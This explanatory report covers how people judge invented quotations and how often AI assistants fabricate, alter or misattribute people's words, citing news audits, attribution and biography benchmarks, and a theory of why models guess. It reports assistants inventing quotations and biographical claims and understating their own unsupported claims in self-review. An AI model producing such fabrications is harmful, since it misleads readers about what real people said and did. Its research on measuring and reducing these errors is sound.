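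Most of the imitations probably did not contradict the speaker's real answer, but a minority misreported the speaker's view as well as the words. The weak correlation gives no sign that participants rated this minority lower. The University of Passau quotes Annette Hautli-Janisz, one of the researchers, as calling it "particularly problematic" that people accept answers with different content as authentic, because someone could use them to misinform the public about a politician's views. The experiment did not test that use directly, since nobody told the model what position to take.

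#### How much the experiment can bear

The real panellists spoke live on television, while the model wrote tidy prose. In 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures*, Herbold said he had expected the imitations to be more coherent because the setting was "a bit unfair". Herbold and colleagues ruled out length and spelling mistakes as explanations for the authenticity ratings, but polish is harder to rule out. Polish also helps to explain the imitations' large leads in coherence and relevance. Those leads could influence preference votes on model answers even if voters had no opinion about who said what. A fairer test of fit would use written statements or transcripts tidied by an editor.

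The imitations did not sound much like speech. Real panellists said things like "I think" far more often than the model did. The model used a wider vocabulary and more abstract nouns, and often repeated the words of the question. Herbold and colleagues had an existing AI model classify the answers as real or imitated, and it was right 89 per cent of the time. The participants had the same clues but no reason to look for them, because they thought they were rating real people. Only seven of the 248 who left comments wrote that the answers seemed suspiciously coherent.

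The ratings were also noisy. Each answer had at least two raters per condition, and Cronbach's alpha, which measures their consistency and is 1 when perfect, never exceeded 0.55. Outright contradictions about authenticity were fairly rare, and averages over 520 answers are steadier than individual ratings. But this noise weakens correlations, so the true correlation between similarity and authenticity could be somewhat stronger than −0.16.

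Edelson and colleagues point out that knowledge can make a falsehood more plausible or help people detect it. It is also unclear which effect knowing the speaker has on invented quotations. Among participants who said they were familiar with the speaker, neither the imitations' advantage nor that of true speakers over random ones was still statistically significant. But the ratings had almost the same distribution as in the full sample, and Herbold and colleagues conclude that the group was too small to show effects of this size.

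GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, and two studies from 2026 give some idea of how people respond to other models, though neither repeats the Question Time experiment. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) asked social media users to rate models' imitations of their own tweets, so each rater was also the supposed speaker. Imitations by Gemini and Llama averaged 3.95 out of 5 for authenticity, and those by DeepSeek and GPT-4o just under 3.7. DeepSeek's tweets were close in meaning to the users' real ones but scored lower, so matching the subject was apparently not enough. Llama did well by reusing the users' vocabulary, and Gemini did as well with less of it. The ratings show that the tweets were good likenesses, but not that the users believed they had written them.

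*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) studied news articles rather than statements by known people. Its 1,054 participants could not reliably tell articles by six language models from articles by people. Participants who claimed expertise in the subject did better (a correlation of 0.35), while political orientation made no significant difference. If the same holds for quotations, knowing the subject might protect readers from invented ones more than the Question Time data could show.

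### Guessing the source

In the Question Time experiment, participants saw the name and the words together. But people often remember a remark and have to work out later who made it. Psychologists call this source monitoring and usually study it with a simple memory test.

*Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring* (Schaper and Bayen, 2025) describes a version with household objects. Students learn a list of objects, each paired with a kitchen or a bathroom. Half the pairings are expected, such as a toothbrush in the bathroom, and half are not, such as shampoo in the kitchen. *Memory and metamemory for social interactions* describes the test, in which the 64 objects from the list appear among 32 new ones. For each object, participants say whether they saw it before and, if so, in which room.

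Other researchers have used people as the sources, pairing them with statements or behaviour that did or did not suit their profession, age, gender or party. In Schaper and Bayen's example, people expect a Republican politician in the US to argue for low corporate taxes, but not to oppose the right to bear arms.

A participant can answer correctly in this test without remembering anything. Someone who has forgotten where the toothbrush was will probably say "bathroom" and will often be right. *Source memory for advertisements* separates the contributions of recognising the item, remembering its source, and guessing its source. Researchers estimate each with a multinomial model, a set of branching probabilities fitted to the pattern of right and wrong answers. *Trustworthy Tricksters* sets out the branches for an experiment on cheating. A participant recognises a face with some probability.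 If they do, they either remember that the person cheated or guess.

The calculation is easiest to follow for kitchen objects that a participant has recognised. Let *d* be the probability of remembering the room, and *g* the probability of guessing "kitchen" when memory fails. Then:

- for objects that were in the kitchen, the probability of answering "kitchen" is *d* + (1 − *d*)*g*;
- for objects that were in the bathroom, it is (1 − *d*)*g*.

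Suppose, using made-up figures, that the answers are "kitchen" 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. If memory is equally good for both rooms, *d* is the difference between them, 0.4, and *g* is 0.5 divided by 0.6, or about 0.83. Participants then answer correctly for 90 per cent of the frying pans in kitchens, although they remember only 40 per cent of the locations. They get the rest right by guessing the usual room, which is also why they are so often wrong about frying pans in bathrooms. The full model has further branches for objects that participants fail to recognise, and uses the new objects to estimate how often people claim to have seen something they have not.

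When researchers separate memory from guessing in this way, they find that people prefer a suitable source mostly when guessing. According to *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?*, Bayen and colleagues demonstrated that expectations seem to influence guessing rather than the ability to remember the source. Memory is often no better for expected sources than for unexpected ones, and Schaper and Bayen report that it is sometimes worse. People may therefore remember who said an out-of-character quotation at least as well as who said one that fits.

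People guess in the same way. In *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations*, participants who recognised a face but had forgotten how the person behaved tended strongly to guess that trustworthy-looking people had cooperated and untrustworthy-looking people had cheated. Sherman and Bessenoff (1999), in *Stereotypes as Source-Monitoring Cues*, found that participants were more likely to wrongly attribute behaviour to a person if it matched a stereotype than if it contradicted one. This happened only when the true source was hard to establish and something had also impaired the participants' recollection; people who can remember the occasion generally rely on that memory.

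*Schematic knowledge changes what judgments of learning predict* reports a test closer to quotation, in which participants studied statements by two speakers. Some learned the speakers' occupations before studying the statements, and others only afterwards. Those who learned the occupations first were less likely to attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. Knowing about the speakers beforehand seems to help, whereas learning about them later gives people a basis for guessing about statements they have partly forgotten.

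In *Metamemory expectancy illusion and schema-consistent guessing in source monitoring*, Schaper, Kuhlmann and Bayen tested and rejected the idea that people guess this way deliberately, to make up for a memory they know is weak. Participants' beliefs about their own memory did not predict their guesses, even when the researchers manipulated those beliefs.

Those beliefs are also mistaken. People predict that they will remember expected sources better than unexpected ones, but they remember unexpected sources better or both equally well. Schaper and Bayen note that when participants could study some pairs again, they more often chose the unexpected ones. A reader with the same habit would check the surprising quotation and trust their memory for the typical one. In Schaper and Bayen's own experiments, a recorded explanation of this illusion that lasted more than seven minutes reduced it but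 did not remove it.

Source guessing can explain why people attribute statements to the wrong person, but not where invented words come from, and a guess is weaker than a belief. The test requires participants to choose between two sources, and outside the laboratory many might say they had no idea. But the research shows that when people can't remember who said something, they rely on how well it fits the speaker, and a reader who meets an invented quotation has no memory of the real occasion to check it against.

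### Sayings that drift to famous people

When the public forgets who coined a saying, it tends to credit someone more famous. Nigel Rees, a compiler of quotation books, named this "Churchillian Drift", and A Way with Words' *Churchillian Drift* reproduces his definition. In *You can quote them*, Shapiro, who edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, calls the people who get the credit "quotation magnets". Shapiro uses Rees's term for grandiose or belligerent lines that people wrongly credit to Winston Churchill. Rees's definition depends on fame, while Shapiro's also requires the line to suit Churchill.

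People seem to be influenced both by how well they know the speaker's name and by how well the words suit the speaker. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who Said It?* cites an example from the writer Ralph Keyes: Americans attribute the saying that golf is a good walk spoiled to Mark Twain, while Germans attribute it to Kurt Tucholsky. People in each country chose a name they knew, but both men were also satirists, so the saying suited them.

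The best-documented case is a story about the supposed rule against ending a sentence with a preposition. In the usual version, an official corrects Churchill's grammar and Churchill replies that this is the sort of English "up with which I will not put". O'Toole (2020), in *Punchline*, reported a version from the West Sussex Gazette of 31 July 1941 that does not mention Churchill. In that version, a superior officer reprimands a former English master, now in the army, for a final preposition. He answers that he will not take orders about his use of English, "a thing up with which I will not put".

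By September 1942 the Wall Street Journal had reprinted a version from the Strand Magazine in which the hero was an unnamed government official. Zimmer (2004), in *A misattribution no longer to be put up with*, points out that Churchill often wrote for the Strand, so the magazine would hardly have left him out if the story had been his. Zimmer thought Churchill's name became attached to the joke only after the war. O'Toole has since reported a wartime example, from the Nottingham Journal of 9 October 1943, in which the initials "W.S.C." appear under a note rejecting a memorandum in "pompous English". That version does not mention prepositions. A Melbourne newspaper printed a similar story in January 1944, with the phrase "pompous and bastard English".

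The joke was newly attributed to Churchill, and its wording kept changing. In March 1948 a minister told the House of Commons that Churchill had written "nonsense up with which I will not put" on a document, and offered it as an example of his forceful English. Ernest Gowers's guide *Plain Words*, published the same year, had "the sort of English" instead of "nonsense". By December the Wall Street Journal was printing it as "arrant pedantry", in a setting that suited Churchill. The document was now a speech to Parliament in the darkest days of the war, and a clerk at the Foreign Office had found the fault.

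These dates show that the joke was in print before anyone is known to have connected it with Churchill, but he may still have heard it and scribbled it on a memorandum. The dates also depend on which newspapers researchers have been able to search, and since Zimmer wrote, they have found earlier examples of both the joke and its connection to Churchill. When a reader asked the New York Times about the anecdote in 1951, "countless readers" sent in versions of it, but according to Zimmer none had an authoritative source.

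## How often do language models invent, alter or misassign people's words?

The joke about prepositions passed through several newspapers over a period of years before it was credited to Churchill, but a language model can credit a saying to the wrong person, or invent one for the right person, in a single answer. Researchers have counted such errors by checking the quotations in models' answers about the news, asking models who wrote a real quotation, and checking models' claims about people's lives. The error rates they found range from a few per cent to well over half, partly because the studies measure different things.

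### Quotations in answers about the news

The EBU and BBC audit that supplied the examples of Sharon Graham and the European Parliament also measured an error rate. The broadcasters chose 30 core questions that their audiences had asked, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?". In late May and early June 2025 they put these questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible. Journalists then evaluated 2,709 answers.

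Questions like these do not ask for quotations, but 1,053 of the answers (39 per cent) contained at least one. The journalists checked whether the quoted words matched the source the assistant cited and whether the answer named the right speaker. They rated each answer's quotations as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. The quotations had significant issues in 12 per cent of the answers that contained them.

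Among answers that contained quotations, 20 per cent of Gemini's and 4 per cent of Copilot's had a seriously faulty one, and the totals imply a rate of roughly one in ten for ChatGPT and Perplexity combined. Copilot also had fewer chances to misquote, since only 28 per cent of its answers contained a quotation, compared with 46 per cent of Perplexity's. About 5 per cent of all 2,709 answers, including those without quotations, had a seriously faulty quotation.

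The journalists gave one rating for all the quotations in an answer, so the 12 per cent combines fabrications, alterations and misattributions. ChatGPT's Trudeau quotation was an alteration, for example, and its Zelensky quotation was a misattribution. The EBU's example of complete fabrication is Gemini's answer to ZDF about Orbán, who was Hungary's prime minister at the time. Gemini wrote that he "is described as" "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", a phrase that does not appear in the source it cited. The phrase sounds like something one of Orbán's critics would say, but Gemini named no speaker, so nobody is in a position to deny having said it.

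This method is good at catching inventions that fit the speaker, because the journalists compared the words with a source instead of asking whether they sounded like the speaker. But the journalists also had to decide how serious each error was, and some may have been more lenient about an altered quotation that kept the gist. The 12 per cent leaves out answers with lesser issues, so it may leave out some of the alterations that suit their speakers best.

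The figure also depends on whether assistants mark quotations. NPR, the American public broadcaster, complained that Perplexity's answer on why Zelensky does not wear suits did not use quotation marks to separate people's actual words from paraphrase. Without them, a reader cannot tell which words are meant to be the speaker's own.

### The BBC's earlier figure

The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024, when it opened its website to the same four assistants. Owen (2025) reports in Nieman Lab that 13 per cent of the quotations the assistants took from BBC articles differed from the original or did not appear in the cited article. In one case, Perplexity misquoted a statement that the singer Liam Payne's family made after his death.

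The BBC's 13 per cent and the EBU's later 12 per cent are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of quotations and the second is a share of answers. A single bad quotation is enough to count against an answer. If every answer contained three quotations and 4 per cent of all quotations were faulty, at random, about 12 per cent of answers would contain at least one faulty quotation (1 − 0.96³ ≈ 0.115). The EBU's figure could therefore reflect an error rate per quotation well below 12 per cent.

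The two figures also cover different problems. The BBC's includes any quotation with altered wording, while the EBU's includes only problems that a journalist considered significant. The EBU's also covers real words credited to the wrong speaker, and quotations from sources other than the BBC.

The earlier figure is also very imprecise because it represents only eight cases out of 62, according to Kowatek's *Over half of LLM-written news summaries have “significant issues”*. The true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 7 to 23 per cent.

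The EBU measures change better by comparing only the BBC's own evaluations from the two rounds. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 per cent. Gemini and Copilot improved, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. Accuracy problems include wrong dates and numbers as well as wrong quotations, so quotations could have improved more or less than accuracy overall.

### Audits of newer assistants

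Companies have since replaced the models tested in both rounds. In the 2025 audit, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis when it published the results. At a United Nations side event in Geneva in July 2026, it called for stronger AI governance. Advanced Television's report on the event, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still cites the October 2025 study.

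More recent audits focus on factual accuracy in general. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions, and that nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of how accurately six commercial chatbots answered questions. Neither audit updates the EBU's 12 per cent figure, because a factual error may be a wrong date rather than a wrong quotation.

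Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* is somewhat more relevant because it deals with attribution. The researchers found that AI search tools fabricated links and cited copied versions of articles. These errors deprive a publisher of credit, but they do not attribute to anyone words they didn't say.

There is some evidence that a newer model can misquote even a text it has just been given. *TimeStampEval* (2025), a study of how well models find passages in transcripts, describes a related project in which researchers asked GPT-5 for the last three sentences of a speaker's passage. The study reports that GPT-5 completed the task more than 90 per cent of the time, but sometimes joined pieces of the passage that the speaker had not said one after another. Such misquotations are hard to catch because a search for any one piece will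 find it in the transcript.

### Naming the author of a real quotation

A news audit mixes misattribution with other errors. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied misattribution separately in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, giving 11 models real quotations and asking who had written them.

Berman and colleagues built their benchmark, AttriBench, from a collection of 500,000 quotations. They kept quotations of 5 to 30 words, took no more than ten from any author, and discarded any that the collection credited to several people. When they checked 200 of the remaining attributions by hand, two were wrong. Discarding disputed quotations made the benchmark's attributions more reliable, but it probably also removed many sayings of the kind that people wrongly credit to Churchill and Twain.

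Berman and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether models credit some groups of authors less reliably than others. The White men in the original collection were more famous on average than the other authors, which would have distorted the comparison. The researchers therefore measured fame by the number of Google results for each author's name, matched each author in the smallest group with similarly famous authors from the other groups, and took the same number of quotations from each. One dataset has 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors, divided equally among Black and White men and women. The other has 7,656 quotations by 3,324 Asian, Black, Latino and White authors.

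The best models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the right author for about 25 to 27 per cent of the quotations in the first dataset and 21 to 23 per cent in the second. At least six of the 11 models scored below 10 per cent on both.

A low score would matter less if the models had mostly given no name rather than a wrong one. Berman and colleagues also report how often a model named nobody, so the share of wrong names is what remains after subtracting those answers and the correct ones. They also used a second prompt, which did not mention the author and asked for a brief summary of the context in which the quotation was written. The table shows results for the first dataset.

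| Model and request | Right author | No author | Wrong author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, asked for the author | 26.7% | 13.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.1, asked for the context | 13.0% | 57.8% | 29.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5, asked for the author | 22.5% | 11.0% | 66.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5, asked for the context | 16.4% | 34.4% | 49.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, asked for the author | 1.7% | 25.5% | 72.8% |

When asked for the author, GPT-5.1 gave a wrong name more than four times as often as it gave none. When asked for the context instead, it often left the author out, but the names it did give were no more reliable. With either prompt, about 31 per cent of the answers that named someone were right. Kimi-K2.5 also named people less often when asked for the context, and about 25 per cent of its answers that named someone were right with either prompt.

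Accuracy rose with the author's fame, most clearly in the best models. Searching Google for the name of an author in AttriBench returns, on average, on the order of 100,000 results, so its scores apply to people who are fairly well known but mostly not household names. Models would probably do better on a head of state and worse on a local councillor.

The effect of fame has two likely explanations. A famous author's words appear more often in training text, so a model has more chances to learn who wrote them. A model might also favour famous names when it guesses, which would make it right more often about famous authors' words. Berman and colleagues mention a version of this, in which a model that cannot recall a quotation reasons that it "is the type of quotation that [author] would have said". People in source-monitoring experiments guess in the same way when they cannot remember who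 made a statement. AttriBench was not designed to show how often models guess like this.

In the first dataset, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about ten percentage points more accurate for White men than for any other group. Differences in fame cannot explain the gaps between groups, because the datasets were balanced for fame.

In another part of the study, Berman and colleagues added five quotations with their authors' names to the prompt, including the quotation in question. The models were then almost always right when asked directly for the author, but some still failed to name the right person when asked only for the context. In the first dataset, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Maverick failed for roughly 15 to 26 per cent of quotations, depending on the group of authors, while GPT-5.1 failed for about 4 per cent. The problem nearly disappeared when the prompt included the words "mentioning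 the author if relevant". Leaving out a name is a much smaller fault than supplying a false one, and Berman and colleagues do not claim that a summary of the context must always name the author.

The test differed from the way most people use an assistant. The models could not search the web and were told to answer in one sentence. Berman and colleagues also switched off reasoning, the step-by-step working that many models produce before they answer, except in GPT-OSS-120B, where they set it to low. The results show what the models could recall without help, and an assistant with a search tool might do much better. But search does not guarantee a right answer. ChatGPT got its Zelensky answer wrong even though the article it cited named the real speaker.

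### False claims about people's lives

Models can also invent acts that fit a person's character, and tests of biographical facts come closer to measuring this. These tests are hard to mark because a checker may not know whether an obscure person won an award. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher who describes himself as not widely known, avoided this problem in *MonperrusBench* (2026) by sending each model the request "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marking the answers from his own knowledge.

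His ranking lists 33 models. Thirteen made no errors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1 made two, Gemini 3 Pro made four and Grok 4 made nine. The worst, the small open model gpt-oss-20b, made at least ten and invented a timeline of his life.

Many of the errors were believable. Some models misdated Monperrus's doctorate by a year, or wrote that his thesis was on debugging or program analysis, when it was on model-driven software engineering. Grok 3 credited him with a tool called AstOrGen, a name similar to that of Astor, which he did create. A DeepSeek model credited him with RepairThemAll, which is the work of his former students. Three models said he had won a European Research Council award, which he has not. Other errors had less to do with what is known of him, such as Grok 4's claim that he is interested in photography. Monperrus sorted the errors by subject and did not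 rate how believable they were, so the published examples only suggest that most errors fitted what is known of him.

The ranking is also weak evidence of which models are more truthful. It rests on one answer from each model about one person, and Monperrus counted errors without dividing by the number of claims, so a model can do well by making few claims. GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest biography and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote the longest, about eight times as long, and made the most. One Qwen model gave no biography, only a statement that there was no widely recognised figure of that name.

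Extending the test to more people would take a lot of work, because somebody who knows the truth has to read the answers and list the errors first. Monperrus found that Gemini 3 Pro could reliably spot errors from a list he had already compiled, but a model using such a list cannot find new errors.

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *The Personalization Mirage* by using fictional people. Their benchmark, MirageBench, gives the model three facts about each of 150 imaginary users. Alex Chen, for example, is a software engineer at a Seattle start-up, went rock climbing at the weekend, and has a cat called Pixel who knocked over a cup of coffee. The model then carries out six tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a letter of recommendation and describing the user's home.

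A model judge, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted 143,616 claims from 12 models by whether they restated one of the three facts, went one common-sense step beyond the facts, relied on a stereotype, or had no basis in the facts. Sun and colleagues call the last two over-inference. These made up 41.6 per cent of claims on average, ranging from 35.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7 per cent for Qwen3-8B. A person who labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's verdicts agreed with it 95 per cent of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

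Some of the 41.6 per cent of claims counted as over-inference may have been true. Each imaginary user had a fuller profile that the models could not see, and the judge applied that label to any unsupported claim, even if the profile confirmed it. Sun and colleagues chose this rule because the model would still have been guessing.

Some of the tasks also invited guesses. Over-inference was highest, at 57.8 per cent, when users asked the models to describe "what you think my apartment/home looks like". A user who asks this knows the answer is speculation, so a wrong guess doesn't deceive them. The rate was 27.0 per cent for birthday gifts, which a model could choose from the user's stated hobbies. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts, the judge found errors in only 0.7 to 4.6 per cent of the inferences.

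The letters of recommendation are the most relevant to real people, because a third party reads them and is likely to take them as fact. In these letters, 40.4 per cent of the claims had no basis in what the user had said, and another 7.8 per cent relied on stereotypes. The models wrote, for instance, that users had "mentored junior colleagues", an invented act that fits because a referee would write it about any competent employee. The users had asked for a convincing letter and provided almost nothing to put in it, so the rate would presumably be lower for someone who supplied a full CV.

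The models' own estimates were a poor substitute for the judge's. Sun and colleagues asked each model to review its answers and label its unsupported claims. Qwen3-8B labelled 13.0 per cent of its claims as over-inference, compared with the judge's 48.7 per cent, while Kimi-K2.5 labelled 58.2 per cent, compared with the judge's 43.1 per cent. Models that reported lower rates of over-inference tended to have higher rates according to the judge, but with only 12 models this pattern could be due to chance.

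### Did the wrong answers fit the person?

None of these tests measured how well an error fit the person it was about. MirageBench comes closest, because Sun and colleagues divided their imaginary users into three equal groups. One group matched common expectations about their occupation or background, like a female nurse who enjoys yoga. Another went against those expectations, like Derek Park, a kindergarten teacher who knits and can deadlift 500 pounds. The third group was neutral.

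Over-inference was 44.8 per cent for stereotypical users, 43.9 per cent for neutral users and 37.0 per cent for users who defied expectations. All 12 models over-inferred more about stereotypical users than about those who defied expectations. Most of this gap seems to come from models inventing less when facts about a person are unusual, and little of it from their inventing more when a person fits a stereotype. The comparison measures how much the models invented about each kind of person, but not whether a given invention suited that person.

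In a small trial with two imaginary users, Sun and colleagues tracked such inferences over a longer conversation. In the second round, GPT-5.5 recorded that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle". It kept this description even after the user mentioned, in the seventh round, visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The instructions favoured keeping old entries but allowed the model to remove one that a new message directly contradicted.

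In *Directional Hallucinations* (2026), four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, answered a neutral question about a news article that they were given in full. An automated checker marked the sentences that the article did not support, and the researchers then classified those sentences as leaning left or right. Researchers could adapt this method to quotations, but they would have to compare each invention with the views of its supposed speaker, because a left-leaning sentence would fit one politician but not another.

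The frequency of in-character fabrication is the rate of false attribution multiplied by the share of false attributions that fit the speaker. The EBU's audit gives a rough figure for the rate, at least for the assistants of mid-2025, but the share is unknown. Published examples make it look high. Few readers would be surprised by the invented or altered words of Graham, the Birmingham council and Trudeau, or by Zelensky praising his own government's deal. However, the EBU chose its examples to illustrate kinds of error, so they may not be typical of the 12 per cent.

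The Question Time experiment measured how authentic invented answers seemed, but the researchers asked the model for imitations, so the results cannot show how often a model produces a convincing false quotation by mistake. Auditors could estimate this by mixing the false quotations they find with genuine ones from the same speakers and asking people who follow those speakers which are real.

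## Why does a model write a plausible quotation when it has no real one?

Perplexity changed Sharon Graham's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the speaker, the sum and the complaint the same. The way language models learn makes such errors likely. Developers can train a model to decline when it lacks the real words, but many of their tests reward guessing, and research on one model suggests that a familiar name makes declining less likely.

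### Opinions repeat, but wording rarely does

In the first stage of training, each passage slightly changes a model's internal settings so that it gives more probability to the words that came next. A union leader like Graham, who opposes pay cuts, will say so in dozens of interviews and press releases, using different words each time. All these passages make the model more likely to follow "Graham said" with an attack on the cuts. But only passages containing a particular sentence make that exact sentence more likely, and there may be just one or two of them. If a user later asks what Graham said, the most probable answer may express her opinion with something of her tone, but in words any union leader might use.

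A quotation is also difficult to reproduce exactly because every word has to be right. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of choosing each word correctly, it will reproduce a ten-word sentence without error only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and a twenty-word sentence about 12 per cent of the time. Many of the wrong versions will contain a near-synonym that barely changes the meaning.

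In a small test reported in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the right university but the wrong year, 2002. DeepSeek gave a title about "Interactive Machine Learning" and named Harvard, while Llama gave one about "Learning and Playing Games" and named MIT. All three titles suit a researcher in Kalai's field.

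They also asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts, but his birthday is in the autumn. A person's work doesn't indicate when he was born, so the model's guesses were no better than random dates. A quotation is more like a dissertation title, because a person's other statements narrow down what they are likely to have said. A model that lacks the exact words can still get the subject and the attitude right, so its inventions tend to fit.

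Kalai and colleagues note that large models rarely make mistakes about facts that many texts repeat, such as Einstein's birthday. The same should be true of the best-known lines from famous speeches, because texts repeat their wording as well as their meaning.

Forgotten wording cannot explain every misquotation. The assistants in the EBU and BBC audit cited articles that contained the real words, and a model that misquotes an article it has just retrieved has made a copying error. Kalai and colleagues report a similar failure when they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three, although the word was in the question. A later DeepSeek model that works through problems step by step could count the letters reliably. Better models may therefore make fewer copying errors, even if they know no more about the speaker.

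### Why accurate prediction can produce false statements

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model, which has been through only the first stage of training, will generally write some false statements even if it was trained only on true ones. Their proof compares writing a true statement with the apparently easier task of recognising one.

They divide all plausible statements into a valid set, *V*, and a set of errors, *E*. They then imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, all of it valid, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It counts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The share of the test that it gets wrong sets a minimum for how often it will write something false:

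error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The last term, *δ*, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it counts as valid and the share of the training text that those statements make up. The gap is normally small after the first stage of training, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

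The inequality follows from the two ways of failing the test. A model that accepts a false statement gives it a fairly high probability, so it will sometimes write it. A model that rejects a true statement gives too little probability to something in the training text. But if the model is well calibrated, all the statements it rejects must together receive about as much probability as the training text gives them. True statements can take up only a little of this total, since there are few of them and each gets a tiny amount, so most of it must go to false statements.

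The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each correct one. A quotation has far more wrong versions, because a politician could plausibly have said countless other things on the same subject. The minimum error rate for quotations therefore depends almost entirely on how well the model can tell the real sentence from a good imitation. If it could do no better than chance, it would get half the test wrong, and the minimum error rate would be close to 100 per cent.

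#### Facts that appear only once

The theory also gives a way to estimate how often a base model will be wrong about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

The calculation uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can infer that there are probably many more still to see. Similarly, if a large share of the facts in the training text appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all, and the model has to guess those. This does not mean that the model forgets whatever it has seen once.

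The full theorem subtracts corrections that shrink as the amount of training text grows. With 100 million training examples, perfect calibration and a 20 per cent share of single appearances, the corrections reduce the minimum for birthdays to about 18 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some well-calibrated method does hardly worse than the share of single appearances, so the estimate is close to the best such a model could achieve.

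Presumably, a large share of a local councillor's public remarks appear only once in training text, because one newspaper printed them, and the share is smaller for a president whom hundreds of outlets quote. But the theorem does not apply neatly to remarks, because it assumes that facts are independent of one another and that each can be written in only one way. A speaker's remarks are related, and newspapers print several versions of the same remark, as they did with Trudeau's. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when a fact can be stated in several ways.

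Whether a misattributed quotation counts as an error depends on the definition. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on an earlier version of this work, points out that the earlier version had no concept of truth apart from the source text. By its definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated only if it produced a statement that was not in Wikipedia, so a model that credits Churchill with the joke about prepositions makes no error if its training text does the same. The 2025 paper defines errors as falsehoods, but its proofs assume that the training text contains none. It treats false training text as an additional cause of errors, and this is probably the source of many misattributed sayings.

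### The incentive to guess

Invented quotations are not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that it would be easy to build a system that never hallucinates. It could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Developers can also teach a language model to abstain during the later stages of training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have too little reason to do this because the tests they use to compare models reward guessing.

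Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 25 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.25 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Any guess with some chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining, so a model that abstains when it is unsure will score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

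Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, where *t* is a stated threshold, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.75, the deduction is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) Under this rule, the guess with a 25 per cent chance of being right scores 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2 on average, so the model should abstain. In general, an answer with probability *p* of being right scores (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*.

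| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score if 25% likely to be right | Average score if 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.50 | −1.00 |

GPT-5.1's score on Berman and colleagues' attribution test depends heavily on how wrong answers are marked. It named the right author in 26.7 per cent of cases and a wrong one in 60.3 per cent. Ordinary marking, which ignores wrong names, would give it 26.7 points out of 100. Deducting a point for each wrong name would lower its score to −33.6, which is worse than the zero a model would get for never naming anyone.

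Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They doubt that adding more hallucination tests would help much, because a model that abstains when it should might do well on those tests and still score worse on the many others that developers use to advertise their models.

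Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, makes the same argument but notes that guessing is sometimes useful. A programmer can run doubtful code and discard it if it fails, but the reader of a news summary has no similarly quick way to check a quotation.

*KARL* (2026), a study of ways to train models to recognise the limits of their knowledge, gives the argument some experimental support. In one comparison, the training reward depended only on whether an answer was right or wrong. Models trained this way were accurate but stopped abstaining altogether. A public benchmark affects models less directly than a training reward does, because it influences what developers choose to work on, and they may have other reasons to reduce false answers.

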